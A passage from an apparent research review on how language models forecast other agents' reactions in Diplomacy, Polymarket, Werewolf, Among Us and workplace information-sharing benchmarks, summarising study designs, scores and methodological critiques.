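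After each round of talks, the harness updated how each player regarded the others, from −2 for an enemy to +2 for an ally. OpenAI's o3 had the highest game score, 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6. The other players also regarded o3 much more favorably than they did Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. When Duffy and colleagues banned messages, o3's lead grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations had limited o3's score, because it was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

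Being liked shows how other players react to a model, but not whether the model can predict how they will react to one another. A model playing France could have excellent relations with both Germany and England and still fail to see that the two were about to attack each other.

A model can also win for reasons other than anticipating how third parties will react. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues rewrote Devstral-Small's instructions to require aggressive play, telling it that holding a position meant a "0% win rate". Playing as France, it then won 9 games out of 10, up from 3. The quoted instructions were about attacking and capturing centres, not working out who had allied with whom. In the main test, France's opponents were also six copies of one weak model, so France could do well with a single rule for how they behave.

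Another experiment came closer to testing third-party behaviour but didn't measure it. Duffy and colleagues put one power in a position where all the others were hostile to it and told it to win them over. For one method, they invited it to turn the others against each other. But they counted a success only when another power became less hostile to the persuader. If Russia had turned on Germany without becoming less hostile to the persuader, the attempt would have counted as a failure.

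The models also broke many promises. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises and another checked whether they were kept. They judged that the four models studied broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. The models broke promises of support most often, 66% to 76% of the time. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the models often wrote support orders that the rules didn't allow. Either way, a player can't assume that Russia will help Turkey just because they agreed to it.

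The harness could support a much better test, because it can replay a single turn up to 120 times. Researchers could replay the Rumania position and change only the evidence of a deal between Russia and Turkey, such as whether they had supported each other's attacks the year before. If Austria defends Rumania when its rivals have cooperated and takes Serbia when they haven't, it is responding to the link between them. Researchers could also have the model playing Austria estimate the probability of a deal before it moves, to check whether it bases its move on a forecast. In forecasting tests built on Diplomacy records, models make such predictions without having to play.

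Training may make models talk more about third parties. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for changes in language models' messages as the models learned Diplomacy by trial and error. One hypothesis from its automated analysis is that the models increasingly built alliances around shared enemies, using "us vs them" language. A model that urges Turkey to join it against Russia may expect Turkey to attack Russia, or it may have learned only that such appeals tend to win support. Comparing its forecasts of Turkey's orders with and without the appeal would help distinguish these explanations.

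## Language models forecasting Diplomacy boards and Polymarket prices

A Diplomacy player's results depend on knowing the rules and anticipating what the other players will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these skills in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They gave language models records of human games and asked them to predict the next board, once with every player's orders and once with only one player's. They made the same comparison on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events.

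### Two conditions and one equation

Call the player whose side the model takes A. Let h be the record so far, a A's orders, b and c the orders of two other players, and o the next board. Then

p(o | h, a) = Σ_(b,c) p(b, c | h, a) × p(o | h, a, b, c),

where the sum runs over everything B and C might do. The first factor is a joint prediction of the others' actions. The second is the world's response once everyone has acted, which in Diplomacy is simply the rules. A model that receives everyone's orders needs only the second factor, while a model that receives only A's orders needs both. Third-party prediction belongs to the first factor, because B's and C's orders may depend on each other.

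The Diplomacy data came from 33,279 games played without negotiation. The engine, a program that applies the rules, reproduced 99.7% of these games exactly, so the researchers could trust it to work out the result of any orders. The Polymarket data covered 4,176 markets and 79 million orders. In most of the test cases, A was a trader who had just placed a large order, and the model had to forecast the price an hour later. The records don't show the offers waiting to be filled, so the price remains uncertain even when the model is given every order.

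Ni and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples from each world.

### How far accuracy fell

A Diplomacy forecast counts as correct only if it gets every unit and supply centre on the board right. A Polymarket forecast counts as correct if it correctly predicts whether the price will fall, stay the same or rise. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

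| Forecaster | Diplomacy, everyone's orders | Diplomacy, A's orders only | Polymarket, everyone's orders | Polymarket, A's orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7 | 20.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1 | 6.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| Simple method | 51.1 | 7.7 | 68.8 | 61.4 |

The simple method for Diplomacy assumes that every order it receives succeeds and that all other units stay where they are. The simple method for Polymarket is LightGBM, a conventional statistical model fitted to all 687,000 training examples.

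About half of the Diplomacy test consisted of movement phases, in which units attack and support one another. Ni and colleagues call these phases "high-interaction". In them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%, and no language model beat the 1.9% that the simple method scored by assuming the other players would do nothing. These percentages come from 1,008 forecasts, so the difference between Qwen3-8B and the simple method is a single board.

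Leaving out the other traders' orders hurt price forecasts less, largely because A's own order often moved the price. Showing Qwen3-1.7B those orders raised its accuracy by about 22 points when A did nothing, but by only about one point when A had placed a large order. GPT-6-Luna did slightly better without the others' orders, which suggests it couldn't use them.

The GPT-6 models might also have memorized the outcomes of the bets. GPT-6-Sol claimed to recall the outcomes of 68% of the test markets and was almost always right about those. It could recall none of the outcomes in a later set of markets, yet its hourly forecasts there were no worse, so memory probably didn't help much. *SocietyBench* (2026) addresses memorization by changing the names and dates in real events before asking models what happened next.

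### Size, history and asking for the others' moves first

More training data taught the models the rules but hardly improved their forecasts of other players. With 16 times as many examples, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in movement phases rose from 30.8% to 87.7% when it had everyone's orders, but only from 1.8% to 1.9% when it had just A's orders.

Model size made little difference either. Given only A's orders, a model with 0.6 billion parameters got 20.5% of all boards right, compared with 20.8% for one with 8 billion, though this is a narrow range of fairly small models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on forecasts about simulated worlds and found a correlation of 0.86 between scores and general capability. Their questions covered much more than what other players would do next.

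Ni and colleagues also gave the models up to ten earlier phases of the game. This helped some models in phases where players retreat or adjust their forces, but accuracy in movement phases stayed below 2%. In a separate set of games with negotiation, they added the messages that A had sent and received. Qwen3-1.7B got 18.3% of boards right without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1%, but about half of that gain remained when they blanked out the text.

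Having the model predict the other players' orders before it predicted the board raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.8% to 22.9% and GPT-6-Sol's from 7.5% to 11.9%. When the game engine worked out the board from the predicted orders, GPT-6-Sol's score rose further, to 17.1%, while Qwen3-8B's rose only slightly, to 23.4%. GPT-6-Sol had therefore been predicting many boards incorrectly because it misapplied the rules to its own predicted orders.

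### When a plan works only inside the model

An agent that plans several moves ahead builds each forecast on the last one, so errors accumulate. Ni and colleagues had the models forecast five phases in a row and scored the final board unit by unit, on a scale where 100 means every unit is right. Qwen3-8B scored 94 when given everyone's orders and 55 when given only A's. With only A's orders but the true board before each step, it scored 87.

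A planner also has to compare orders it might give, including ones that nobody gave in the recorded game. The researchers replaced A's orders and used the engine to find the true effect. When the new orders made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a change in 60% of cases if it saw only A's orders, and in 29% if it saw everyone's.

Orders in Diplomacy are secret and simultaneous, so changing A's orders cannot change what B and C do in the same phase. A sound comparison of A's options would therefore use the same forecast of B's and C's orders each time. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models predicted different orders for the other players each time and attributed the effects of those differences to A's move. Tang and colleagues' robot car made a related mistake when changing its own planned path changed its forecast of the kind of driver it was facing.

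GPT-6-Sol predicted nonexistent changes more often when it knew everyone's orders (83%) than when it didn't (40%). It also gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts, which would make some effects appear where there were none.

To test whole plans, Ni and colleagues started from 500 positions and had DipNet, a program trained to imitate human Diplomacy players, choose orders for ten phases inside each language model's simulation of the game. The engine then replayed A's orders against opponents that were also controlled by DipNet but responded to the real board. A plan succeeded if A finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

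| Model imagining the game | Orders it received | Success inside the model | Success in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | A's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | A's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |

When DipNet chose A's orders on the real board throughout, A succeeded in 65.0% of games. Part of the shortfall comes from the replay, in which A kept following old orders even after the real board had diverged from the imagined one. But the same replay was used when the model received everyone's orders, and Qwen3-8B then overestimated success by only 5 points, compared with 41 when it had to imagine the other players. A plausible reason for the larger error is that the imagined rivals were too passive, since almost any plan works if nobody attacks.

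In a more realistic test, A chose from up to ten sets of orders at every movement phase. When Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the larger dataset, was given the opponents' upcoming orders, it helped A almost as much as the engine did. Without that information, which no real player has, it gave A almost no benefit. Offering more options raised A's predicted gain but not its actual gain. Choosing the option with the best forecast tends to select forecasts that are wrong in A's favour.

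Even poor forecasts were somewhat useful for training. A program trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of its test games. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised that to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% for a program trained on 2,000 real games.

### How much of the gap could anyone close?

A large fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at predicting others. At the one-lane gap, each car goes first half the time, so even a perfect forecaster's accuracy drops from 100% to 50% when it doesn't know what both drivers will do.

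Diplomacy is much less predictable, because forecasting the board correctly usually requires guessing many units' orders correctly. If the other players have 25 units and a forecaster has an independent 90% chance of getting each order right, it will get all 25 right only 7% of the time. Some wrong guesses do no harm, since different orders can lead to the same board, but the measure is still very strict.

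Counting only exactly correct boards can even rank forecasters in the wrong order. DipNet correctly predicted 45.9% of the other players' orders, compared with 30.7% for Qwen3-8B and 20.7% for GPT-6-Sol. Yet when the engine resolved DipNet's predictions, only one of the 1,008 boards in movement phases was right. Assuming that nobody else would move gave 19 correct boards, because that assumption, though a very poor predictor of players' orders, is exactly right in the few phases where nothing else moves. A fairer score would increase with the probability a model gives to each player's actual orders, and to combinations of them.

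Ni and colleagues had no human baseline, so their study can't show how close the models came to a skilled player. Simulated worlds make it easier to find out how accurate a forecast can be. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) proposed running the same starting position many times and comparing a forecast with how often each outcome occurs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, estimated a ceiling for forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. On a scale where 100 is the ceiling, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 29. An "expert" system, which was GPT-5.6 Sol with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, scored 51 using the same observations, so in that game, at least, much of the models' shortfall was avoidable.

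### Plans and reactions to one another

The gap in Ni and colleagues' study combines two kinds of failure. A model may fail to predict what each player intends to do, or it may fail to account for how the players' choices depend on one another, and only the second is a failure of third-party prediction.

Their results suggest that the first kind accounts for much of the gap. Players' orders rarely affect one another in the phases when they retreat or adjust their forces, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy in these phases still fell from 100% to 40% when it wasn't shown the other players' orders. These phases made up about half of the test, so they account for about 30 of the 44 points the model lost overall. They account for about 26 of the 69 points lost by the version trained on 16 times as many examples.

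The researchers also tested two-player games, which have no third parties. The models had not trained on these games but forecast them well enough when given both players' orders. When Qwen3-8B had only A's orders, its accuracy in movement phases fell from 53.0% to 0.9%. Not knowing one rival's plan was enough to ruin the forecast, so it is unclear how much misjudging the links between rivals worsened the seven-player forecasts.

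Researchers could measure those links by adding a third condition, in which they give the model both A's and B's orders and ask it to predict C's, much as Tolstaya and colleagues did with pairs of vehicles. They would have to score only the predictions of C's orders, because revealing B's would improve the forecast of the whole board even if B and C had nothing to do with each other.

A better forecast of C's orders still wouldn't show a reaction to B, because C can't see B's orders before giving its own. C can react only in the next phase. To test whether the model anticipates that reaction, researchers could change B's orders so that B attacks C, let the engine compute the new board, and ask the model what C will do next on both the original and the altered board. Records of human games don't show what C would have done on the altered board. DipNet could supply C's orders, because it always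 gives the same orders in the same situation. The test would then show whether the model can predict how DipNet, playing C, reacts to B.

On Polymarket, traders can respond to one another within the hour. Researchers could show a language model the orders from the first half hour and ask it to predict those in the second, although a burst of trading might come from traders reacting to the same news rather than to one another.

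### Social world models

Other researchers have built models specifically to predict how people or groups will respond to an action or event, which they often call social world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from models of physical, digital and scientific worlds by the importance of beliefs, goals and norms. Most social world models leave out third parties' reactions to one another or don't test them separately.

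In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict how prices on Polymarket and a rival site, Kalshi, would move after a news event. On Kalshi, their model got the direction right in 84.5% of the cases where news seemed to explain the move, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5. But another language model had picked those cases after seeing how the price moved. Across all Kalshi cases, their model got 58.9% right and GPT-5.5 got 56.4%. Across all Polymarket cases, their model did worse than a method that used only past prices. The model also predicts one price for the whole crowd, so its forecasts can't show how one trader reacts to another.

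Models of conversation represent the participants separately. Foresee and Act, a method from *Social World Models* (2025), predicts one likely next state before the agent speaks. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps several hypotheses about what the others know and want, predicts several possible responses, and revises the hypotheses after seeing what happens. On a set of difficult role-playing scenarios, its agent scored 4.49 for achieving its goal, compared with 3.58 for Foresee and Act. Each scenario has only two characters. *SocialDreamer*'s equations allow for more, but within a round each participant responds to the agent's action and not to the other participants' replies.

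*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to third-party prediction. Its model predicts several possible responses to an action, along with the probability and consequences of each. A response includes everything the other parties say and do before the agent's next turn, so it can include B answering C. The researchers trained the model by replaying the same moment in simulated conversations 50 times.

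In one test, Ni and colleagues had an agent mediate between several parties with conflicting preferences. When the agent planned for only the most likely response, the average movement towards consensus fell from 0.063 to 0.053, which supports their advice to plan for a range of possible actions by others. However, an agent that chose among candidate actions without forecasts scored 0.062, almost the same as the full version. Another language model rated the full version's mediation skill much higher than that of the agent without forecasts (4.33 against 3.32). No comparison removed only the parties' responses to one another from the forecasts.

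*CivWorldBench* includes an experiment that could isolate such links. Li and colleagues ran saved games with and without an edit and asked models to predict the difference. One type of edit changes the diplomatic attitudes that affect relations between civilizations, which is close to changing only the link between B and C. The main scores average over eleven types of edit. Predicting no effect would score 0, but nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. Like the Diplomacy models, these models often predicted effects that weren't there, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, chosen to have little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

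Some studies judge a social world model mainly by how well the agent performs. Luo (2026), in *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence*, trained a small model to coordinate several simulated characters and measured its success mainly by whether it completed its tasks and satisfied the characters. *MetaMind* (2026) has agents infer one another's goals from their behaviour, and its main results also measure task performance. An agent can do well on such measures without forecasting accurately. Similarly, Cicero's wins don't show how much its predictions of other players' deals contributed.

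*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 113 works for experiments that assigned an action, observed a real person's response and scored a forecast of that response. It found only two, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models included such an experiment. Ni and colleagues' study does not meet this standard either, because the people in its records chose their own moves and the opponents in its tests of new moves were programs.

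Jiang and Wang propose a negotiation in which the experimenters choose at random whether a system makes a concession or repeats its offer with a reason. The system forecasts in advance how likely the other person is to accept after each message. Testing third-party prediction would require two people, B and C. The experimenters would choose at random which message B sends to C, and the system would forecast C's reply to each possible message without sending any itself.

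## Language models in Werewolf and in group conversations

Werewolf is a party game about finding liars. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a player, and each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. The villagers win by voting out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. Some villagers have special powers, such as the Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and the Doctor, who can protect one player from the werewolves.

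Language models can often win Werewolf without reasoning about other minds, although researchers have used the game to test how well they do this. Researchers chose it because, like Diplomacy, it seems to require players to predict often how others will react to one another. If B accuses C, it seems that A must judge whether B is an honest villager or a werewolf trying to get rid of C, how C will answer, and whom the others will believe.

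### Voting for whoever looks suspicious

If werewolves hesitate or contradict themselves a little more often than villagers do, a villager can win by voting each day for whoever looks most suspicious. A player who worked out everybody's beliefs and goals would usually vote the same way, so the vote doesn't reveal which method the player used. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) calls this the "cue-sufficiency problem". Werewolves can use an equally simple strategy of trying to seem innocent and joining in whenever the villagers turn on another villager.

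*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a cruder example, from a model that had trained on Werewolf. Three villagers repeated most of their Seer's speech word for word. One of them, Shirley, referred to herself by name, as the Seer had. All four then voted out a werewolf. Copying an honest Seer is a good strategy, and it requires no idea of what anyone else believes. The model also copied others in Chameleon, a game it hadn't trained on, where one player doesn't know the secret word and has to hide that. In that role, it repeated another player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player.

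### Adding a Jester

Mittal added a third side to Werewolf, a single Jester who wins if the other players vote the Jester out. The Jester therefore tries to look like a werewolf.

| Player voted out | Villagers | Werewolves | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|
| A werewolf | Closer to winning | Closer to losing | Still playing |
| A villager | Closer to losing | Closer to winning | Still playing |
| The Jester | Lose | Lose | Wins |

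A werewolf now has to think about how other players will affect one another. Suppose A is a werewolf and B is the Jester. If B acts suspiciously and the villagers vote for B, A loses even though nobody suspected A. To prevent this, A has to foresee the villagers' reaction to B and steer them towards someone else. A has an advantage over the villagers because it knows who the other werewolf is, so it can infer that any other player who looks suspicious is the Jester or a wrongly accused villager.

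Each game had ten players: six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the Seer, whose reliable information would have made suspicion matter less. After a debate, the players voted publicly and gave their reasons. Anyone who had received votes could respond before a final vote. In each game, one model played every role. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B played 20 games each. In half of the games, the Jester could read notes on which tactics had worked, written by the same model after earlier games.

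The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. Werewolves played by GPT-4.1 voted for the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, compared with 20% to 30% for DeepSeek and 30% to 40% for Llama. Such a vote is self-defeating, and the werewolves' instructions included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

The werewolves' votes also mattered. If one player dies on the first night, nine remain and it takes five votes to remove someone. If both werewolves vote for the Jester, three more votes are enough. If neither does, all five votes have to come from the other seven players, who include the Jester.

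Mittal also counts the werewolves' killing of the Jester at night as self-sabotage, but this is more debatable. The werewolves lost a chance to kill a villager, but they removed the danger that the Jester would win.

### Could the villagers have done better?

To check that the Jester caused the villagers' losses, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play 11 games, all of which the villagers won. They won about 35% of games with the Jester and otherwise matching settings. Mittal concludes that the model had won the two-sided game by following suspicion and failed once it had to consider three sets of goals.

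But even perfect reasoning might not have saved the villagers. Other players found the Jester about as suspicious as the werewolves, and both much more suspicious than anyone else. Suppose the villagers can pick out these three players but can't tell them apart, so they vote out one of the three at random each day. They win only if both werewolves go before the Jester does, which has a probability of

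2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

This is close to the 35% that Mittal observed, but the match may be partly luck because the calculation ignores what happens at night. The villagers' success could therefore have fallen from 100% to about a third simply because the Jester was a good actor. Even a villager who fully understood the Jester's goal would need some clue to who the Jester was.

To look for such clues, Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games and guess each player's role. It identified villagers 84% of the time but the Jester only 25% of the time, no better than choosing among the four roles at random. A stronger model might detect clues that DeepSeek missed.

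The werewolves' votes are better evidence than the villagers' losses, because a werewolf can at least rule out its partner. Even so, a werewolf might vote for the Jester because it does not realize who the Jester is, or because it follows the crowd without predicting anything. It might also expect the villagers to vote the Jester out anyway, and join them so as not to stand out. In that case it has predicted their reaction correctly and failed only to act on it. Mittal measured behaviour and makes no claim about what the models represented. Asking each werewolf before the vote who it expects to be voted out, and what it expects to happen next, would help to separate these explanations.

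Each model played only ten games in each condition, so the differences between the three models are uncertain. If werewolves cast the self-defeating vote in 7 of 10 games, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The evidence for GPT-4.1 is stronger. When Mittal reassigned the roles at random in every game, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 72% of 32 games without the Jester's notes and 93% of 30 games with them.

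Some of the notes contain sophisticated reasoning. In one of DeepSeek's notes, the advice was for the Jester to vote against someone other than the main suspect, to look like a werewolf deflecting attention. The Jester was also to wait until the main suspect had gone, to avoid looking like a villager. Mittal's software found contrasts of this kind in 15% of DeepSeek's notes, 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. But the Jester reads these notes, and they concern how others will react to the Jester. The werewolves got no such notes.

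### Tests of newer models

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3 are old models by the standards of late 2026. Newer models have played far more games, but mostly with two sides. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,472 eight-player games of ordinary Werewolf, played by models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best and helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their side when they played the Seer, perhaps because they shared what they knew in ways that made others suspicious. These games had no Jester, so the results can't show whether newer models playing as werewolves would avoid GPT-4.1's mistake.

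Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for the more complicated game Blood on the Clocktower, comes a little closer. In that game, the good team loses if the players execute the Saint, one of its own members, so evil players can win by turning the others against the Saint. The leaderboard records that the Saint was executed in 61 of 1,322 games between models that include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That is under 5%, but not every game has a Saint, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many did. The Saint is also easier to handle than the Jester, because the Saint wants to survive and can warn the others.

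*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) asked players what they believed rather than relying on wins. The study covered 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which one or two impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. Before and after each discussion, every player estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor.

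Wins were a good guide to a model's ability as a crew member, since its rating, based on wins, had a correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy of its estimates. For impostors, the rating had a correlation of only 0.22 with how far the model lowered the crew's suspicion. An impostor can win without fooling anyone, for example by surviving until time runs out. When all the players in a game ran on the same model, discussion raised suspicion of the impostors on average, for every model.

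### When one player accuses another

Asking about beliefs can also show what an observer learns when one player accuses another. The accusation should raise or lower the observer's suspicion of the accused, depending on how the two players are related. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that C is a werewolf, and then B accuses C. If B is a villager, B might be twice as likely to accuse C if C is a werewolf. A's estimate should then rise from 33% to 50%. If B is a werewolf, B might be only half as likely to accuse C if C is a werewolf too, since they would be partners. A's estimate should then fall to 20%.

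Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested whether models make this distinction. From 200 seven-player games between language models, they collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They gave each message to 40 open-weight models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the position of a player on the villagers' side. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (clearly a villager) to +3 (clearly a werewolf), then read the message and reported how much each rating should change.

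On average, models became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. After a villager directly accused another player, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 and suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51. When the accuser was a werewolf, the shifts were only slightly smaller, at +0.74 and −0.34.

How much the model had trusted the accuser beforehand made a larger difference. The table shows the average shifts for the smallest and largest groups of models when the accuser was a werewolf.

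| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Accused, models up to 4 billion | Accuser, models up to 4 billion | Accused, models from 30 billion | Accuser, models from 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | −0.48 | +0.60 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.47 |

Yang and colleagues criticize the models for believing trusted accusers who were really werewolves. This seems harsh, because the real error was the earlier one of mistaking a werewolf for a villager. A model that has made that mistake has good reason to believe the werewolf's accusation.

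When the accuser was distrusted, small models still grew more suspicious of the accused, and even came to trust the accuser more. Large models became slightly less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser, as the example with B and C suggests they should. But large models also believed trusted accusers more readily than small models did, so size seems to have made models rely more on their view of the accuser.

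Relying on an existing view of the accuser helps only if that view is right. Larger models were somewhat better at telling werewolves from villagers before the accusation. Models above 10 billion parameters gave the two average ratings about 1.3 points apart, compared with 0.8 for the smallest models. But when a large model wrongly distrusted a villager, an accusation by that villager raised the model's suspicion of the accuser by another 0.39 points on average.

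The study left out the leading closed models. The models also saw their own earlier ratings when they reported a change, which may have influenced their answers. The observer, A, only had to interpret what B had done to C, not predict what they would do next. Researchers could use the same games to test prediction by asking A how C would respond to B and whom the other players would then vote for.

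### Deciding whom to tell

In ordinary group conversations, predicting how two other people will interact often matters most when someone has a secret. Suppose A is planning a surprise party for C and wants C's flatmate B to bake a cake. B's help is worth 1 point to A, and a spoiled surprise would lose A 4 points. If q is the probability that B tells C, telling B is worth 1 − 4q points on average, so A should do it only if q is below 25%.

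A's friendship with B is a poor guide to q, because B may be fond of A and still mention the party to C. The probability depends on how B and C usually talk to each other and on what B knows. If B arrived after A had explained that the party was a surprise, B could give it away by accident.

To predict what B will pass on, A therefore needs to keep track of who has heard what. FANToM, a 2023 set of test questions, measures this using conversations that people join and leave. A model reads the whole conversation, then answers questions about what one person believes or lists everyone who knows a certain fact. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question about who knows or believes a piece of information.

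In 2023, GPT-4 scored highest of the models on that measure, with 12.3%. In a 2026 retest on 174 of the original 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original study. The retest used a language model to mark the answers, while the original used simpler automatic methods. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the change in marking is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

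The newer models did better at choosing between two answers than at listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a man who had joined late knew a story told before he arrived. In a real group, that mistake could lead A to assume B knows the party is a secret. GPT-5.5 made the opposite kind of mistake when it didn't count people as knowing something unless they explicitly said they had learned it. A few of the questions were also faulty. In one conversation, a man greets a newcomer by the name of a woman who had left earlier, so it is unclear what he thinks the newcomer has heard.

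Unlike FANToM, *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires models to tell others what they know. It contains 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents that run on the same model, know different facts and can send public or private messages. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources (HR) agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The manager needs to learn the rules from HR, but HR must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. In the paper's example, the manager asks finance a question that only HR can answer, and HR names the employee in the public channel.

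Another language model scored the conversations on whether agents shared the right facts with the right people, asked the right people for what they needed, learned it quickly and avoided serious leaks. The combined score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if the agents fail completely on any one of these.

YS and colleagues also tried two ways of getting agents to think about the other participants. In one, a "coach" (a second call to the same model before each turn) wrote a note on what the others knew and wanted. In the other, the agent kept a running record of the same things throughout the conversation. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, except for the leak rate.

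| Model | Help | Sharing | Asking | Serious leaks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.44 | 0.15 | 9.2% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | Coach | 0.52 | 0.18 | 1.9% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | Running record | 0.54 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.75 | 0.22 | 8.1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | Coach | 0.78 | 0.29 | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | Running record | 0.77 | 0.28 | 7.6% | 0.60 |

GPT-5 with a coach had the highest combined score of the six models tested. All six were worst at asking, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32. Their instructions listed the facts they could share, but they had to work out which facts they were missing and who might know them. They did nearly all their learning in the first four rounds, although conversations lasted 18 rounds on average.

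Across all six models, 31% of scenarios had a serious leak without help, compared with 13% with the coach. The coach also prevented leaks better than the running record did, possibly because its note also covered how the other agents were dealing with one another, while the record described what each of them knew, wanted and thought of the agent itself. This is only a guess, because the two methods differed in other ways, such as how much of the conversation they reread.

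The scenarios don't require much third-party prediction, because each agent's instructions already specify what it may share and what it must keep secret. It is as if A had instructions on whether to tell B about the party. A better test would leave out these instructions and vary only the link between B and C, as in the test suggested for Austria in Diplomacy. B would report everything to C in one version and hardly speak to C in the other.

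Still, skill at tracking who knows what seems to carry over to keeping secrets in games. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games. One was Spyfall, in which everyone except a hidden spy knows a location and must avoid revealing it. Models' success at keeping the location secret correlated at 0.91 with their FANToM scores, but at 0.51 or lower with their scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. These figures are rough because they come from only ten models.

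### What predicts success in social games

*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) found only a weak link between how well models predict other players and how often they win. Eight models, including GPT-5 and Kimi-K2, played 928 games with two to five players. The games included Survivor, in which players with limited ammunition try to be the last one alive, and Scheduler, in which players have to agree on one option although each prefers a different one. In every round, the players talked privately in pairs, predicted what each of the others would do, and then acted.

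Shoresh and colleagues measured several traits for each player and fitted a statistical model to find which ones separated higher scorers from lower scorers. Influence over others and being easy for others to predict were the most important, followed by learning from earlier rounds (also called adaptability) and assertiveness. Planning and theory of mind mattered least. Theory of mind here means how accurately a player predicted the others' next actions.

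Their results don't quite support their suggestion that it may be better to talk, influence events and adapt than to "overthink the situation". In some of these games, influence is almost the same thing as success. In Scheduler, for example, a player who talks everyone into its favourite option counts as influential and, for the same reason, gets the best score. Accurate prediction may also be what makes influence possible, since an agent that knows what B wants can make B a better offer. The statistical model already includes influence, so its estimate of the effect of prediction leaves out any benefit that comes through influence.

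The measurements also have problems. A language model read the transcripts and rated influence and learning, but a second model gave exactly the same rating only 54% of the time. The prediction score combines forecasts of how B will treat A with forecasts of how B will treat C, and some games had only two players, so they had no third party. The study therefore can't show how much third-party prediction helps.

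Results from other studies are mixed. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* analysed 90,720 four-player games in which one player has a slightly different secret word from the rest. A model's influence correlated strongly with how central it was in the pattern of votes (about 0.87). Skill at spotting the impostor correlated less strongly with winning (about 0.61), and that correlation was not statistically significant. In *SOCIALGYM*, by contrast, models' ratings in games with hidden roles correlated strongly with scores on two theory-of-mind tests (0.87 for FANToM and 0.90 for the other). The ratings also correlated with tests of general knowledge and reasoning (about 0.8), so much of the link may come from some models being more capable overall.

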